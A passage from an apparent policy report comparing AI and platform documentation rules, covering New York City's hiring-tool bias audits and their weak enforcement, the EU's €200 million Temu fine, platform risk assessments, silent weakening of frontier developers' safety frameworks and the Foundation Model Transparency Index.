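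Companies have an incentive to be precise in documents that can protect them. An employer that wants a Californian court to give weight to its bias tests has to show what it tested, when and with what result. Companies may therefore keep precise files for regulators and courts while publishing vague statements.

### One résumé-screening tool in three places

Suppose an employer uses the hiring tool to screen résumés in New York City, the EU and California, and the rules in all three places cover that use. The table shows the main documents required once the EU's rules on high-risk systems apply.

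| Document | Place and author | What can carry over | What needs separate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit summary | New York City; independent auditor, posted by the employer | Description of the tool; applicant records | Impact ratios by sex and race, every year |
| Technical file and declaration of conformity | EU; vendor | Description of the tool; test results | Tests against thresholds set beforehand; risks to health, safety and rights |
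| Data protection impact assessment | EU; employer | Vendor's account of the tool and its data | Whether the employer needs to score applicants at all |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | EU; public employers and private providers of public services | Relevant parts of the data protection assessment | Effects on other rights; oversight and complaints |
| Privacy risk assessment | California; employer | Purpose, data and safeguards | Weighing of benefits against harms |
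| Employment records | California; employer | Applicant records and test reports | Four years of records on automated decisions |

The employer must also notify applicants in all three places, and each notice has its own required content.

The description of the tool is the easiest part to reuse, because the version number and the list of inputs are the same everywhere. Test results are harder to reuse. In the earlier example, women's overall pass rate was 90 percent of men's, so the New York summary would report an impact ratio of 0.90. If the vendor's EU file applied an 80 percent threshold to the same ratio among capable applicants only, the tool would fail at 67 percent. Both documents would be accurate, but a rejected applicant in California would probably find the European figure more useful, if her lawyer could obtain it.

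Data on race are even harder to share. New York's auditor needs them, but EU law restricts their collection. The 2026 amendments let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the provider may not give other parties access to the data and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. A vendor that collected European applicants' ethnicity data under this rule could not simply send them to an auditor in New York.

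### The case for and against reuse

The AI Act lets a city council copy or refer to parts of its data protection assessment in its fundamental rights assessment. *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses that the two assessments still have different legal purposes and scopes. In similar cases, the council may also rely on an earlier rights assessment or one by the provider, but it must update any part that is no longer correct.

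Cross-references save the council time but may make more work for the authority. The council has no general duty to send its data protection assessment to anyone, so if its rights questionnaire only refers to "section 4" of that assessment, an official may have to request the assessment before she can judge the answer.

The most obvious argument for reuse is that it saves work. A small vendor that has to describe the same training data in four formats has less time to test its tool. Reuse can also improve consistency, because separate teams can easily describe different versions of the tool or give conflicting accounts of its purpose. California's privacy regulations let a business use an assessment that it wrote for another purpose, as long as it adds anything California requires that the original lacks. The EU goes further for cybersecurity. Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk AI system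 counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if it meets certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products.

That works for cybersecurity because both laws address much the same danger. The rules on hiring tools address different ones. New York's audit measures differences by sex and race, California's privacy assessment mainly covers what happens to personal information, and the EU's technical file covers health, safety and fundamental rights. Their criteria also differ, so a conclusion under one set of rules cannot replace a conclusion under another.

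A job applicant in New York needs a short summary, while an EU inspector needs enough detail to find a mistake, so one document for both would probably be too long for the applicant or not detailed enough for the inspector. Copying the vendor's description into several documents also repeats its errors in each one, so officials who compare the documents will find no contradiction to investigate.

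There is therefore a stronger case for sharing facts and keeping judgments separate. The employer and the vendor could keep one description of the tool, one version history and, where the law allows, one set of test records. New York's auditor would still calculate the 0.90 figure, and the vendor would still have to report in its EU file that the tool had failed at 67 percent.

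## Do organisations produce the documents the rules require?

New York City's Local Law 144 largely leaves employers to decide whether they need an audit. Researchers and state auditors have examined what employers decided and how closely the city monitored them.

### A search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search as a job seeker would for the required bias audits and the notices that tell applicants about an automated tool. The students had an hour of training. They searched in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers asked them to record anything that might qualify, then checked what they found and removed the mistakes. They also emailed the employers to ask whether the students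 had missed anything. Twenty-six replied, and their replies revealed two more audits.

| | Employers | Bias audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents.

The researchers drew the 391 employers at random from a list of 511 that was not representative of the city's employers. Most of the 511 were organisations that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so professional jobs were probably overrepresented. They had also added employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot search that summer, which probably raised the rate.

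Other features of the study lowered the figures. The law lets employers send notices only to applicants, and the students could not see these because they did not apply for any jobs. Employers also put documents in page footers, drop-down menus and lists of frequently asked questions, so the students may have missed some. Students who ran out of time had clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. Even if an employer has posted a document, it is of little use to applicants when a trained searcher can't find it in half an hour.

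### What a missing audit can mean

It would be easy to conclude that 95 percent of these employers were breaking the law, but the study cannot support that. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no document and cannot tell whether the law required one. They list seven possible explanations. The employer may:

- use no automated tool
- use one without having heard of the law
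- have decided that its tool is not covered
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit and be withholding it
- notify applicants by email or post instead of on its website
- have posted the documents where nobody could find them

An employer that uses no tool has done nothing wrong, but one that uses a covered tool while looking for an auditor is breaking the law. The third explanation may or may not involve a breach, because coverage depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's output. Two supermarkets could get the same scores from the same hiring tool, but only the one that ranked applicants mainly by score would need an audit. Applicants cannot see how much weight an employer gives the scores, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging an employer's view that its tool is not covered.

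The compliance rate therefore can't be calculated, because the students' results don't show how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. If only 20 did, including all 18 that published audits, then 90 percent of the covered employers had published. If 200 did, the figure would be 9 percent.

Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said that Local Law 144 did not apply to them. They may have been right, but nobody outside those companies had checked. One of the other three said that it used automated tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. This is lawful, and it means there is no audit for a researcher to find.

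Even the 18 published audits do not give a firm count of covered employers. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool. A cautious company might publish an audit that the law does not require in order to avoid a dispute, and an auditing firm has a commercial reason to encourage this. Several documents that the students took for notices were actually statements that the employer did not use automated tools, or did not rely on them alone. A tool can still be covered by the law when the employer does not rely on it alone.

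### Which audits employers publish

The missing audits may also differ from the published ones. The 18 published audits included only 13 distinct reports, because some employers used the same vendor audit. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold from the federal guidelines.

This could mean that the tools treat groups fairly equally. But Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors for a companion study, which Wright and colleagues cite, and the auditors said that in their experience many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

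An employer has a financial reason not to publish its results. The city can charge penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, based on the top penalty for one violation every day, although the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. A lawyer might well advise an employer that publishing is riskier than not publishing.

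There is little direct evidence that employers withhold unfavourable audits. The researchers knew of one employer that had taken down its audit before the study began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, and the employer did not answer when they asked about it. It might have been hiding the result, or it might have stopped using the tool, as the law's supporters would have wanted. Without more cases like this, nobody can tell how much fairer the tools look in published audits than they are in general. But an average of published audits is not an estimate for all the tools in use.

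### The state's audit of the city

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces Local Law 144, can ask employers questions that students cannot, but it rarely did so, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. The state's auditors examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. They interviewed officials at three city agencies, read the department's procedures, tested its complaint system and rechecked some of its work. Timko and Schmidt describe these methods in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for a consultancy that offers help with bias audits, so they have a commercial interest in stronger enforcement.

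DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. According to DLA Piper, the state's auditors said the gap arose because DCWP had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office when it judged possible violations.

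The comparison is better evidence about the regulator than about employers in general. All 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers known to have published audits. The lists left out companies that published nothing, so the department was checking those that had most visibly tried to comply, and it still missed most of what the state's auditors found. The 17 violations are potential, not proven, and one company could account for more than one of them.

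DCWP received only two complaints about automated hiring tools over the two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), an AI-assisted local news report on the audit and a bill that followed it. Mayuga, then the commissioner, told the city council in June 2025 that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. She also said the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to make up for this.

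The low number of complaints, only two, is not reassuring, because complaining was difficult. The state's auditors tested the process by calling 311, the city's hotline, about automated hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls were misdirected and never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report that the hotline told one caller to send the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Most of the test calls were not recorded in the system as complaints about hiring tools.

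A working hotline would solve only part of the problem. On its complaints page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP invites people to report employers that used a tool without an audit, a posted summary or notice. But applicants who received no notice usually can't tell that a tool was used, so employers that break the notice rule are unlikely to attract complaints about it.

DCWP told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relied mainly on complaints, did not routinely check whether companies had renewed their yearly audits, and had never examined why complaints were so rare. Non-compliance may not have been widespread, but DCWP's methods were very unlikely to detect it if it was.

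Sources disagree on whether DCWP could have investigated more actively. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The state's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement, which the department rarely undertook. The department's reply supports the auditors' reading, since it defended its reliance on complaints by citing limited resources rather than limited powers.

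### What the city has done since

DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the audit's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better case tracking, checks on whether companies renew their audits, and more use of the technology office's expertise. It also agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. An investigator can judge much better whether a tool's score decides the outcome, and therefore whether the law covers the tool, by watching a recruiter use it than by reading a summary on a website.

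But the department declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found, although it might look into some of them. Timko and Schmidt still expect more structured enforcement. For employers that publish nothing, the refusals seem to matter more than the promises, because better reviews of published audits won't affect them.

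The department's leadership and budget have changed since then. Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, told the city council in May that DCWP had 409 staff and authority to employ 561, the highest number in its history. The argument from resources will be weaker once those posts are filled. Levine also listed the department's recent cases, which included a $5 million recovery from three delivery apps, a settlement over fast-food workers' schedules and almost $1 million in restitution from employment agencies. None of the cases he listed was brought under Local Law 144. Testimony at a budget hearing is not a complete record of enforcement, but Levine would probably have mentioned a first major case on AI in hiring.

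By November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, had listed algorithmic decision-making among the new commissioner's early priorities. The firm advised companies to list their automated hiring tools and expected a new research and analytics division to help the department with complex investigations. This is a forecast from lawyers who defend companies, and they have reason to take a threat of enforcement seriously before the department brings any cases.

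The New York City Council's Local Law 25 of 2026, *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report*, orders a study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees. A bill introduced in May would create an office of AI oversight inside DCWP, which would run its own online complaint portal and tell the public about it. According to Hoodline, the office could recommend enforcement but not impose penalties. The bill would make complaining easier, but applicants would still have to know that a tool had assessed them.

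### Counting governments' own documents

New York City's agencies must report their own use of algorithms every year under a separate law, Local Law 35. City & State (2026), a magazine on New York politics, reported in August that a state audit had found that the city relies on its agencies to say which AI tools they use. The city's technology office responded that its March report had documented a record number of tools. That is some evidence of effort, but the number could have risen because agencies reported more fully or because they bought more software. To tell which, someone would have to look independently for tools that agencies left out.

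National governments face the same difficulty to different degrees, depending on what triggers the duty. In Australia, every covered agency must publish a transparency statement, and an agency that does not use AI must explain why, so a reader with a list of the covered agencies can see which statements are missing. The reader cannot check individual tools in the same way, because agencies need not publish their registers.

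The UK and Canada require a document for each tool, which gives the public more information but makes missing documents harder to spot. A British ministry that has published three records may have three tools that fall within the rules, or ten. If it has ten, some of the other seven might be exempt, and the ministry might have misjudged the rest. A Canadian department that fails to recognise that its software "supports" an administrative decision will publish no Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the public will have no sign that one is missing. US federal agencies must assess high-impact AI but don't have to publish the assessments, so outsiders can't count them.

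### Making gaps visible

Lawmakers can reduce null compliance by deciding which organisations are covered, or by making organisations that think they are not covered record their reasons. The European Commission designates each very large platform by name, so a reader can compare the audits published under the Digital Services Act with the list of platforms that had to publish one. The EU's AI Act will require providers that exempt their own systems from the high-risk rules to record their reasons. If New York City had required the 23 employers that considered themselves outside Local Law 144 to file a page explaining why, the department could have started by checking those explanations.

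A missing report is easier to notice when it is due from a frontier developer than from an employer. California's SB 53 requires a transparency report with each new model, and model releases are public, so anyone can look for the report that day. If it is missing, the developer can argue that an updated model is not "substantially modified", or that it trained the model with less computing power than the law's threshold. Outsiders can usually only estimate how much computing power a developer used. Employers can similarly claim that their tools are not covered, but frontier developers are few and well known, and journalists and researchers already watch them closely.

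New York's public list of registered developers will remove part of the doubt in 2027, but a company could still stay off the list by deciding that it falls below the thresholds. The public will also be unable to check whether listed companies have made every required filing. For example, only an official would notice if a developer never sent the state its confidential summary of risks from internal use.

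## Do the assessments and statements say anything a reader can check?

Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, wrote the yearly risk assessment that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires of very large platforms. In May 2026 the European Commission fined the company €200 million because the assessment was inadequate.

### What was wrong with Temu's assessment

The case against Temu began with outside complaints, including one in May 2024 from BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, according to Jahangir (2026) in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*. The Commission sent the company questions that June and October, opened formal proceedings at the end of October and published preliminary findings in July 2025. The €200 million fine was the largest under the DSA up to that point, exceeding the €120 million fine against X for transparency failures.

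The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three defects in the 2024 assessment:

- Temu relied on general information about risks in online retail instead of specific evidence about its own service, such as public reports and tests.
- It seriously underestimated how often consumers in the EU are likely to come across illegal products.
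- It did not properly assess how the design of its service could spread those products, including its recommender systems and a programme in which influencers promote goods.

An assessment based on general information can be accurate but useless. If the hiring company wrote only that automated hiring tools can disadvantage women, an employer still wouldn't know whether this one does.

The Commission needed evidence from outside Temu to show that the company had underestimated the problem. It had an independent testing organisation do mystery shopping, buying products from the site as a customer would. A "very high percentage" of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. A "high percentage" of the baby toys posed risks of medium to high severity, because they contained chemicals above the legal limits or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. Data from customs and market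 surveillance authorities also showed high rates of non-compliance in the categories they had tested. BEUC had published its own tests in February 2025, and Jahangir reports that these found phthalates, chemicals linked to reproductive harm, in toys at up to 240 times the legal limit.

None of this evidence covers everything Temu sells. Testers and customs officers have good reason to check the products they expect to have problems. The Commission's announcement also omits the failure rates and the number of products bought, so readers cannot work out how far off Temu's estimate was. But several separate sources agreed, and Temu controlled none of them. Their agreement is strong evidence that a low estimate was wrong for chargers and toys, and weaker evidence about the rest of the catalogue.

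The finding about influencers extends the assessment to activity outside the platform. Temu pays influencers commission on the sales they bring in, often through posts on other companies' social networks. Catalina Goanta, a professor at Utrecht University who studies this kind of marketing, told Jahangir that the Commission had never before acknowledged it as a risk factor under the DSA. In her view, a marketplace has to show that it knows about and controls the consequences of its operations, wherever they occur.

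### Temu's reply and what happened next

Temu disagreed with the decision and called the fine disproportionate. It said the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect its current systems. This is a reasonable point, since a document from 2024 is a poor guide to a marketplace in 2026. However, the Commission also drew on an interim assessment from 2025, and Temu's statement to Jahangir included no figures showing that later assessments or products were better. Tar and Crofts (2026) reported in August, in *Temu companies appealing €200m EU fine*, that two Temu companies had appealed, so a court may yet disagree with the Commission.

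The DSA also required Temu to submit a plan to correct the breach. The Commission accepted the plan in October, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu promised a risk analysis tailored to its platform, and "reliable metrics" to measure whether its countermeasures reduce the risk. It will also assess the limits of its content moderation, whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods, and how sellers exploit its features to promote them. Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026.

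Three weeks later the Commission announced a separate preliminary finding about Temu's conduct. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* describes ineffective product checks, weak content moderation and an ineffective system of sanctions. AsiaOne's *EU charges Temu for not doing enough to stop illegal product sales* (2026) says Temu now risks a second large fine. The May decision was about whether Temu had assessed its risks properly, while the November finding is about whether it did enough to reduce them. Temu could have avoided the first fine by describing its illegal products accurately, but doing so would not have been a defence to the second charge.

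### The standard that follows from the decision

Platforms had little official guidance before the fine. The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had published a report on the first round of assessments, but they said explicitly that it did not evaluate the assessments or give guidance on compliance. So platforms have to infer what an acceptable assessment looks like, and the Temu decision is their best source.

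It implies that the author must use evidence about its own service, including unwelcome evidence published by others. Estimates of how often something goes wrong must be close to what an outside tester would find. The author must also treat the design of its service as a possible cause of harm. The action plan adds that the author should measure whether its countermeasures work.

A reader can check a claim that gives a figure and says how it was measured. Suppose a marketplace writes that unsafe chargers are "rare" on its site. If a critic buys 100 and finds that 10 fail, the marketplace can reply that 10 percent is rare. If the marketplace had instead written that 1 percent of a random sample failed a named safety test in March, the critic could repeat the test on a random sample of 100. Ten failures, where about one was expected, would show that the figure was very probably wrong or out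 of date.

A cautious lawyer would normally recommend the word "rare". The Temu decision makes this advice riskier, because the Commission treated the lack of specific evidence as a defect in its own right. A platform can no longer assume that a claim is safe because it is too vague to disprove.

The decision does not specify how many illegal products are too many, or how large a sample a platform should test. It also concerns a harm that is unusually easy to check, since anyone can send a charger to a laboratory, while nobody can test the effect of a video feed on an election that way.

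### Platforms' reports on rights and elections

Civil society groups have reviewed what the platforms wrote about these harder subjects. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) read the 2023 to 2025 assessments by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, and judged their treatment of fundamental rights against the DSA and established standards for human rights assessments. It summarises the results in *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), an article published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups to which ECNL belongs.

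ECNL found "some progress" over the three rounds, though its article does not specify where. Many of the reports are more than 100 pages long but still lack the detail needed to understand the platforms' decisions. The reports often describe risks in general terms, and they focus less on fundamental rights than on other risks. Some of the data are irrelevant, and some claims about risks and countermeasures have no evidence. The platforms also often fail to reflect the EU's range of countries and languages, even though content moderation that works in German may not work in Maltese.

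*From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy, compares the reports platforms published in November 2024 and November 2025, focusing on elections and civic debate. It rates the 2025 reports on a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong", with "limited" in the middle.

| | Examines its own design | Breadth of civic risks | Effect of measures can be assessed | Openness about staff and consultation |
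|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook, Instagram) | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| Google (Search, YouTube) | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| X | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

No company scored above the middle of the scale on any criterion. The lowest scores were for whether a reader can assess the effect of countermeasures. The platforms list many countermeasures but disclose no baselines, measurable outcomes or comparisons with what would have happened without them. For example, a platform might report that it labels misleading posts about voting. To judge the labels' effect, a reader would need to know at least how many people saw such posts before and after the platform introduced the labels.

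The reviewers also found that platforms mostly blame "bad actors", such as foreign governments and networks of fake accounts, and treat their recommender systems as neutral tools that these actors misuse. Temu likewise failed to examine its own design. Meta's reports for Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although Instagram has younger users and more political influencers. Like Temu's reliance on information about the whole sector, this raises doubt about whether the reports assessed the risks of each particular service.

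Some passages were better. LinkedIn considered whether its design might make harm worse, but largely concluded that its professional character protects it. TikTok described its recommender systems more clearly and acknowledged that they can spread content very quickly, but disclosed no negative findings. X's report was well organised and more explicit than its competitors' about chilling effects, where people stop speaking because they fear the response. X did as well as LinkedIn and Google overall, which is perhaps surprising given its fine for transparency failures, but a company can publish a clear report without being open in other ways.

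These ratings are judgments by campaigning organisations, which chose their own benchmarks. The DSA does not explicitly require some of what they ask for, such as data on the diversity of political content each user sees. The organisations published no matching ratings for the first round, so the table shows how good the second set of reports was but not how much it had improved. They also judged only the published versions, and the Commission may have received more. Still, the two reviews covered different subjects and found the same main weakness, which is that readers cannot tell whether the countermeasures work.

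Access to platforms' data could help readers check these claims, and the DSA gives researchers a right to some of it. ECNL warns that platforms may restrict access, as X has done, and that many organisations lack the technical skills to analyse what they get. It wants the Commission to specify the data that platforms must disclose.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessments are easier to check in one respect, because a reader can recalculate the impact level from a department's scores. But the reader cannot tell from this whether the department answered the questions accurately. Most readers cannot check data protection assessments even to this extent, because organisations do not have to publish them.

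### How developers change their promises

Anyone can read the current text of a frontier developer's safety framework, but a reader who relied on last year's version also needs to know what has changed. A developer could replace a promise to test every model with a promise to run one test a year, and customers who had read the old promise might never notice.

Zhu set out to measure how often this happens. Zhu collected 43 versions of frameworks from the twelve developers that had published one, along with each developer's own account of its revisions. These accounts ranged from a blog post to a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked. Seven developers had issued more than one labelled version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment, which produced 710 entries.

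A change counted as material if it altered the scope of a commitment, its threshold, who was responsible, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the developer's account alone. In the example of the weakened testing promise, there are three possibilities:

- "We have reduced our testing commitments" announces the change.
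- "We have revised our testing commitments" partly announces it, because the reader learns the subject but not the direction.
- An account that never mentions testing leaves the change silent.

The "silent revision rate" is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. On the strict reading, a partly announced change counts as silent, and on the lenient reading it does not. The developers' accounts covered eight of the twelve pairs, with 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partly announced:

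Strict rate = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%

Lenient rate = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

The other four pairs were revisions by xAI, which published no account, so no rate can be calculated for them. The figures also exclude five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, because a redline shows every change by definition.

Zhu draws no conclusion about the motive for the silent changes. A patient reader could find them by comparing the two versions of a framework, since both are public in most cases. But few readers will make hundreds of comparisons, and a developer's summary can give the wrong impression. Google DeepMind had set its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version compared progress only with "historical rates". An outsider could have argued about whether progress had doubled from its 2020–2024 rate, but could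 hardly do so with the new wording. Even so, the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

OpenAI's first framework committed it to keep enabling outside research and government access. The second kept only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation, and OpenAI did not include this reduction in its list of twelve changes. Anthropic published marked-up copies of five of its seven revisions, but not of the largest, which contained 86 material changes. In its account, Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened some commitments, but did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

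Longer accounts were not much better than short ones. The rate tended to be lower when the developer listed more separate changes, although eight pairs are too few for a firm estimate. Zhu therefore wants the law to require a list of every material change and its direction, instead of the general justification that California requires.

### Did the promises get weaker?

Zhu also reports that 230 of 306 traced changes (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Moving a commitment does not necessarily weaken it, but the percentage is the same without those cases.

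Three-quarters of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened them, but the developers also added 173 new commitments, including 57 in Meta's 2026 revision alone. If these additions are included, weakenings make up slightly less than half of the total. A simple count also gives a minor promise about paperwork the same weight as a promise not to release a dangerous model, so neither percentage shows whether the frameworks became safer or less safe overall.

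The developers were more open about strengthening their frameworks than about weakening them. On the strict reading, their accounts omitted 70 percent of the weakenings they could have covered, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. This pattern held for seven of the eight pairs. Zhu suggests that the people who write the accounts may simply be promoting the new commitments, which seems at least as likely as deliberate concealment. Either way, someone who follows only the announcements will think the frameworks are getting stricter faster than they are.

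Claude, a language model, did most of the coding, including the first pass through all 710 entries. Its maker, Anthropic, is one of the developers in the study. Zhu then reviewed the disputed entries, but no other person coded them independently. Repeated runs of the same model agreed well with one another. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 entries. Their agreement with Zhu's codes on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

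Most of these disagreements were about the line between "announced" and "partly announced", which affects the strict rate. On the sample, the other models' strict rates were 52 and 55 percent, while Zhu's was 58. The line between "partly announced" and "silent" was clearer, but an earlier round of checking had moved 84 changes across it. That lowered the lenient rate and did not affect the strict one. The claim that developers' accounts fail to identify more than half of material changes is therefore safer than the exact figure of 64 percent. Zhu has published the texts and codes, so readers can redo the work by hand, which most of the documents in this section do not allow.

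### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what developers disclose about their models. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and gave 13 of them a score out of 100. Each indicator covers information that a company could publish, such as where it got its training data, how much computing power it used or how it tests for risks. Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, the researchers collected public information with help from AI agents, whose findings they checked by hand. All the companies could respond.

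| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which may be better able than consumers to demand information before they buy.

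The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The fall is real for some companies but hard to interpret as a trend, because the researchers changed both the indicators and the list of companies in 2025. Newcomers such as xAI pulled the average down, and a company could lose points without withdrawing anything if the new questions were harder. Among companies scored in both years, Amazon lost 2 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The clearest evidence of backsliding, which doesn't depend on the scoring, is that AI21 Labs published its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was one of the highest scorers.

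A company's score also partly reflects the effort it put into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports and discussed them with the researchers scored considerably higher than those that did not. The indicators measure whether information has been published, so a false figure could earn the same point as a true one unless someone noticed.

Most companies publish the results of many tests of what their models can do and what risks they pose, but readers usually cannot check these results. Companies often say little about their methods, and outsiders usually could not repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a high score reflects the model's ability or answers that were already in its training data.

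Training data is one of the subjects the companies disclose least about, and even a full description would be hard to verify. Shen and colleagues distinguish between checking that a developer used the data it listed and checking that it listed everything. If a developer names ten datasets, an outsider with samples of them may be able to test whether the model was trained on each one, but she would have to guess what an unlisted eleventh was to discover it. Shen and colleagues expect some checks to start only when a data worker or supplier who knows the truth complains.

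### Is it all box-ticking?

When the Commission fined Temu, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that risk assessments "are not box-ticking exercises". Two months earlier, ECNL had asked whether they were, and *From First to Second Iteration* warns that they could become a "compliance ritual". Similar doubts about disclosure are older than the DSA. Shen and colleagues cite an analysis of 18 transparency policies by Fung and colleagues, which found that public disclosures are often ineffective or even counterproductive because of poor information and loopholes. They also cite Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who argue that most people neither understand compulsory disclosures nor find them useful.

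Defenders can reply that assessments shouldn't be judged by how useful they are to outside readers. Writing one may help before anyone outside the company sees it, because someone inside has to ask a question that nobody had asked. Perhaps no one at the hiring company thought about older applicants until an engineer had to fill in a section on who might be harmed. If the company then changed the training data, the assessment helped those applicants, even if the published version was vague and no applicant read it.

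This is plausible, and it means that a poor document does not prove the exercise was pointless. It also makes the benefit very hard to observe from outside. The best evidence that asking for a document can change what organisations do comes from the Transparency Index. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to write reports and spent months discussing them. Wan and colleagues say that companies set up internal processes to write the reports, and published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

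But the change was mostly in disclosure. Some companies clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data, which informed readers but didn't change how anyone built a model. The improvement also owed a lot to persistent outsiders who would publish a ranking. Scores fell a year later. The improvement shows that companies can respond to a request for information, but not that they build safer products as a result.

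Consultation offers a more direct test of the reply that writing an assessment changes decisions. If it does, some platform should be able to name a risk it rated differently, or a feature it redesigned, because of what people told it. Both reviews of platform assessments looked for such examples. ECNL could not tell how consultation had influenced the platforms' analysis or countermeasures, and *From First to Second Iteration* found no traceable evidence that consultation had altered any countermeasure. The platforms may have made such changes without reporting them, although a company under pressure to show that it listens has a strong reason to report them.

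Temu's case also gives the defenders little support. The company says it has strengthened its risk assessment, governance and user protection since 2024. If so, it did this while the Commission was investigating it, and the pressure of an investigation explains the changes more simply than the experience of writing the assessment does. The Commission's preliminary view in November was that the company's controls were still ineffective.

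The evidence suggests that requiring documentation can make a company collect and publish information it would otherwise have ignored or kept to itself, especially when someone competent will read the result. We don't know whether it often changes the product. Lawmakers could help answer this by requiring each assessment to state what the organisation decided differently because of it. For example, a company with a hiring tool might write that it had retrained the tool in February, and that the pass rate of capable older applicants had risen from 35 to 50 percent. An organisation that had changed nothing would have to say so or invent a change, and an auditor could check whether a reported change was real.

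## What do auditors test, and does it matter who hires them?

Suppose the hiring company reports that it retrained its tool in February and that more capable older applicants now pass. An auditor who wants to check this can choose from five techniques, which come from financial auditing. The auditors of very large platforms relied on the same five in the first round of audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA), as Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond the Checkbox*:

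- inspection: the auditor examines a document, log, setting or piece of code, such as the record of the February retraining
- observation: the auditor watches someone carry out a procedure, such as an engineer running the quarterly test
- inquiry: the auditor asks people who should know, usually managers
- confirmation: the auditor gets evidence directly from a third party, such as an employer that received the new version
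- re-performance: the auditor repeats the procedure, for example by recalculating the pass rates from the applicant records

Inquiry is usually the weakest method, since managers tend to describe a procedure as it is supposed to work. Observation is less reliable because people follow procedures more carefully while an auditor is watching. Re-performance is stronger. It would expose a wrongly calculated pass rate, but it might not reveal that the company had left some applicants out of the records.

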